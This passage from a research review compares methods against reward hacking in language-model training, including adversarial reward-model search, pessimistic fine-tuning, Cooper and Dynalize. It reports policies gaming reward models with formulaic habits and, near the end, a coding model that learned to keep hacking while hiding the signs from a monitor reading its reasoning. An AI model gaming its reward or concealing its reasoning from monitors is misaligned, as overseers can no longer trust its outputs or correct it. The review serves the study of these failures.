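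They also ran the search against three leading reward models, and human judges agreed that the selected response was worse in 79 to 100 per cent of the pairs, depending on the reward model. The rest would include some false negatives, but far fewer than if every output of a competent policy were labelled negative.

Policies trained on the new reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on an ordinary one. Their peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit is a longer period of safe training, which is useful when developers can't tell exactly when to stop. The process took about three times as much computing as ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 of the selected responses made the final policy worse, possibly because the responses were too alike.

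The pessimistic fine-tuning of Xu and colleagues needs no second reward model. It minimises

E[r(best of 64)] − E[r(reference)] + β × (loss on the human comparisons),

with β set to 10. Training lowers the relative score of the best-of-64 response whether it is good or bad. Only the human comparisons protect the good ones, by raising the loss if the reward model stops predicting what people prefer.

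They tested the result on summaries of online posts, with a language model judging whether each summary was better than a person's. When the reward model simply selected the best of several samples, the win rates were:

| Samples | Ordinary reward model | Pessimistic reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.4% | 38.2% |
| 32 | 32.0% | 36.6% |
| 64 | 32.0% | 39.2% |
| 128 | 34.2% | 36.8% |

(The caption attributes these figures to IMDB, a set of film reviews, but the paper's introduction and later results attribute them to the summaries.) The pessimistic model did better at every size, though its lead shrank from about 10 points to under 3. But the ordinary model's win rate was still rising at 128 samples, so this comparison shows no reward hacking for the pessimistic model to prevent.

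Reinforcement learning tested the defence much harder:

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | no | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | no | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Pessimistic fine-tuning prevented the collapse to 7.2 per cent, but performed hardly better than the ordinary reward with a KL penalty. Combining pessimistic fine-tuning with the KL penalty was worse than using either alone, which suggests that the combination was too conservative.

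Selecting the best of 64 responses can move a policy only about 3.2 units of KL divergence (log 64 − 63/64) from the policy that produced them. The policy without a KL penalty ended 114 units from its reference. The pessimistic reward therefore remained usable far from the responses whose scores training had lowered, and it isn't clear why. The gain was larger on the film reviews, where the policy had to write positive endings. The policy scored 98.3 for positive sentiment, compared with 91.8 for the ordinary reward with a KL penalty.

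### Checking outputs, or describing what is wrong with them

If a program can check an answer, the reward model can learn from labels that are nearly always right. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) applies this to mathematics, starting with a common rule-based checker that extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with a reference answer. On a benchmark for such checkers, 345 of the 360 responses it accepted were correct (96 per cent). But it also rejected 204 correct responses, more than a quarter of all its rejections, mostly because it couldn't parse the way they presented the answer.

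Cooper uses only the reliable half of this information. In each training step, the positive example is a response that the checker accepts. An assistant model rewrites that response to end in a wrong answer, and the result becomes the negative example after the checker confirms that its answer fails. The reward model, which also receives the reference answer, learns to score the original above the rewritten version. Cooper never uses the policy's own failures as negatives, nor its correct answers in unusual formats.

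The table gives average accuracy on five sets of problems for two small language models:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

With the fixed reward model, accuracy on one of the sets collapsed around step 120, just as the training reward jumped to nearly 1. With Cooper, the training reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept rising. The paper's average of 38.9 for the fixed reward model with Qwen doesn't match the model's five scores.

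Retraining thus stopped the reward model from doing harm, but the retrained model beat the plain checker by only half a point. Where a good checker exists, the learned reward adds little. The experiment also doesn't show whether the reward model had to change during training, since a fixed model trained beforehand on similar rewritten answers might have resisted hacking too. Accuracy alone can't show whether the policy's solutions became less varied.

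Many tasks have no checker at all. For these, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, have a language model describe in words what the policy is doing wrong. Their method, Dynalize, leaves the reward model unchanged and runs alongside training:

1. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent responses. For each one, it also gets the reward score and whether that score was above or below the average for the same prompt.
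2. It looks for bad habits among the high-scoring responses and writes a description of each. A habit must appear in responses to at least two prompts.
3. A further check discards any description that an existing penalty already covers. At most one new penalty joins the list each time.
4. A smaller language model checks every response against the whole list, and the response loses 0.5 points for each penalty it triggers.
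5. If no sampled response triggers a penalty any more, Dynalize removes it.

Baldo and colleagues trained a language model for 200 steps on two tasks, replying to counselling patients and writing short stories. The reward models came from human preferences, those of clinical psychologists in the counselling task. Separate benchmarks, scored by language models, measured true quality:

| Training | Counselling, best (1–6) | Counselling, step 200 | Stories, best (0–100) | Stories, step 200 |
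|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With the method, quality peaked higher and fell much less afterwards, so the method does more than delay the decline. Policies trained with it received lower reward scores than the unprotected policies, as expected if the unprotected policies got some of their reward from hacking.

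The unprotected policy fell into a narrow set of habits. By the end of training, about 60 per cent of its counselling replies began with "Okay", up from almost none, and nearly all its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Its counselling replies showed more than four of the listed habits on average, compared with fewer than two under Dynalize. The habits also spread to the reasoning it wrote before answering, which the reward model never scored. In story writing, the share of reasoning texts that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1 to 59 per cent.

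Most of these habits are harmless in a single reply. Opening with "Okay", for example, is a problem only when most replies do it, but the penalty applies to every reply that opens this way. Ordinary good replies therefore lose some reward, which is a mild form of false negative. The penalties can also overlap despite the check for duplicates. Four of the 20 counselling penalties concern unrequested or overlong explanations of how or why a technique works. If these were active together, a reply that usefully explained an exercise could lose points several times. The higher quality scores suggest that the benefit outweighed this harm.

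Dynalize also reacts late by design. The "Okay" habit grew just as fast as it did without protection until a penalty named it.

### Does the policy find a subtler way to cheat?

Retraining corrects the errors that the policy has already exploited. Under the same optimisation pressure, the policy may find others, or it may settle on flaws that the reward model can't detect. In their survey, Wang and colleagues argue that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often stabilise their shared blind spots instead of removing them. They describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor checked a coding model's written reasoning for signs of hacking. When training also penalised those signs, the model could learn to keep hacking without showing them in its reasoning. Wang and colleagues also report that repeatedly retraining a reward model reduces over-optimisation only with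 certain ways of updating the model and reusing old data.

Baldo and colleagues tested whether a corrected reward model stays corrected. They used the habits that Dynalize had found in counselling to build about 15,000 new comparisons, each pairing a high-scoring reply free of those habits with one that had at least one of them. They added these to the original 30,000 or so and trained a new reward model, but its accuracy on held-out comparisons barely changed, from 78.5 to 78.6 per cent. When they trained a policy on it, quality again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, though the bad habits were mostly different ones. Even when the policy had to continue its own conversations for several turns, it hacked the reward in partly the same ways.

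This is strong evidence against correcting a reward model once and then trusting it. Dynalize instead keeps looking for new habits throughout training, and it raised quality with the new reward model too. But it depends on a language model recognising each habit as bad. That model is instructed to leave genuine quality alone, so it would never penalise a flaw that it mistakes for quality. The benchmark could miss the same flaw, because language models played both the patient and the judge. Three different judges rated Dynalize's replies as better, so a quirk of one judge probably doesn't explain the result, but a preference shared by all three could. Ratings from the psychologists whose preferences trained the reward model would be a better test.

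After two rounds of retraining, Adv-RM's search no longer found responses that fooled the reward model. This shows only that the reward model resists that particular search. The search can't find errors that both of its reward models share, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge, because it relies on the two disagreeing. For example, all the models in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles overrated the list-writing habit.

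Xu and colleagues prove that if the true reward is among those their model can represent, then with enough data the pessimistic reward selects responses nearly as good as any best-of-n selection that the data cover. But their bound on the shortfall is very loose, because it grows with (1 + e^R)², where rewards lie between −R and R. For R = 5, this factor is about 22,000, and ruling out the largest possible shortfall would take more than a million comparisons even in the most favourable case. The experiments are better evidence than the proof, though they too rely on a language model's judgement.

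The music system's discriminator kept training alongside the policy, but this did not prevent reward hacking on its own. When Wu and colleagues removed their hand-written penalties, the policy produced sequences that broke the basic format for chords, which a discriminator should detect easily. Perhaps it didn't help because the rewards are added together, so the policy can give up some of the discriminator's reward if it gains more from the other. The update rule may have made this worse, since the discriminator trains only while its own reward is high. Adding a single penalty for invalid sequences was enough to restore sensible chords. Retraining alone failed similarly in CoRe, where the videos became nearly static. CoRe adds anchors to address this, but its run was too short to establish whether they work.

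Cooper has the strongest protection, because its positive labels come from a checker that the policy's training does not change. The reward model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark stayed near 89.7 per cent during training, but that benchmark doesn't consist of the policy's own answers. The policy's rising accuracy on test problems is better evidence that the protection works. However, the checker evaluates only final answers, so a response that reaches the right number through faulty or invented steps can become a positive example, and the reward model learns to score it highly.
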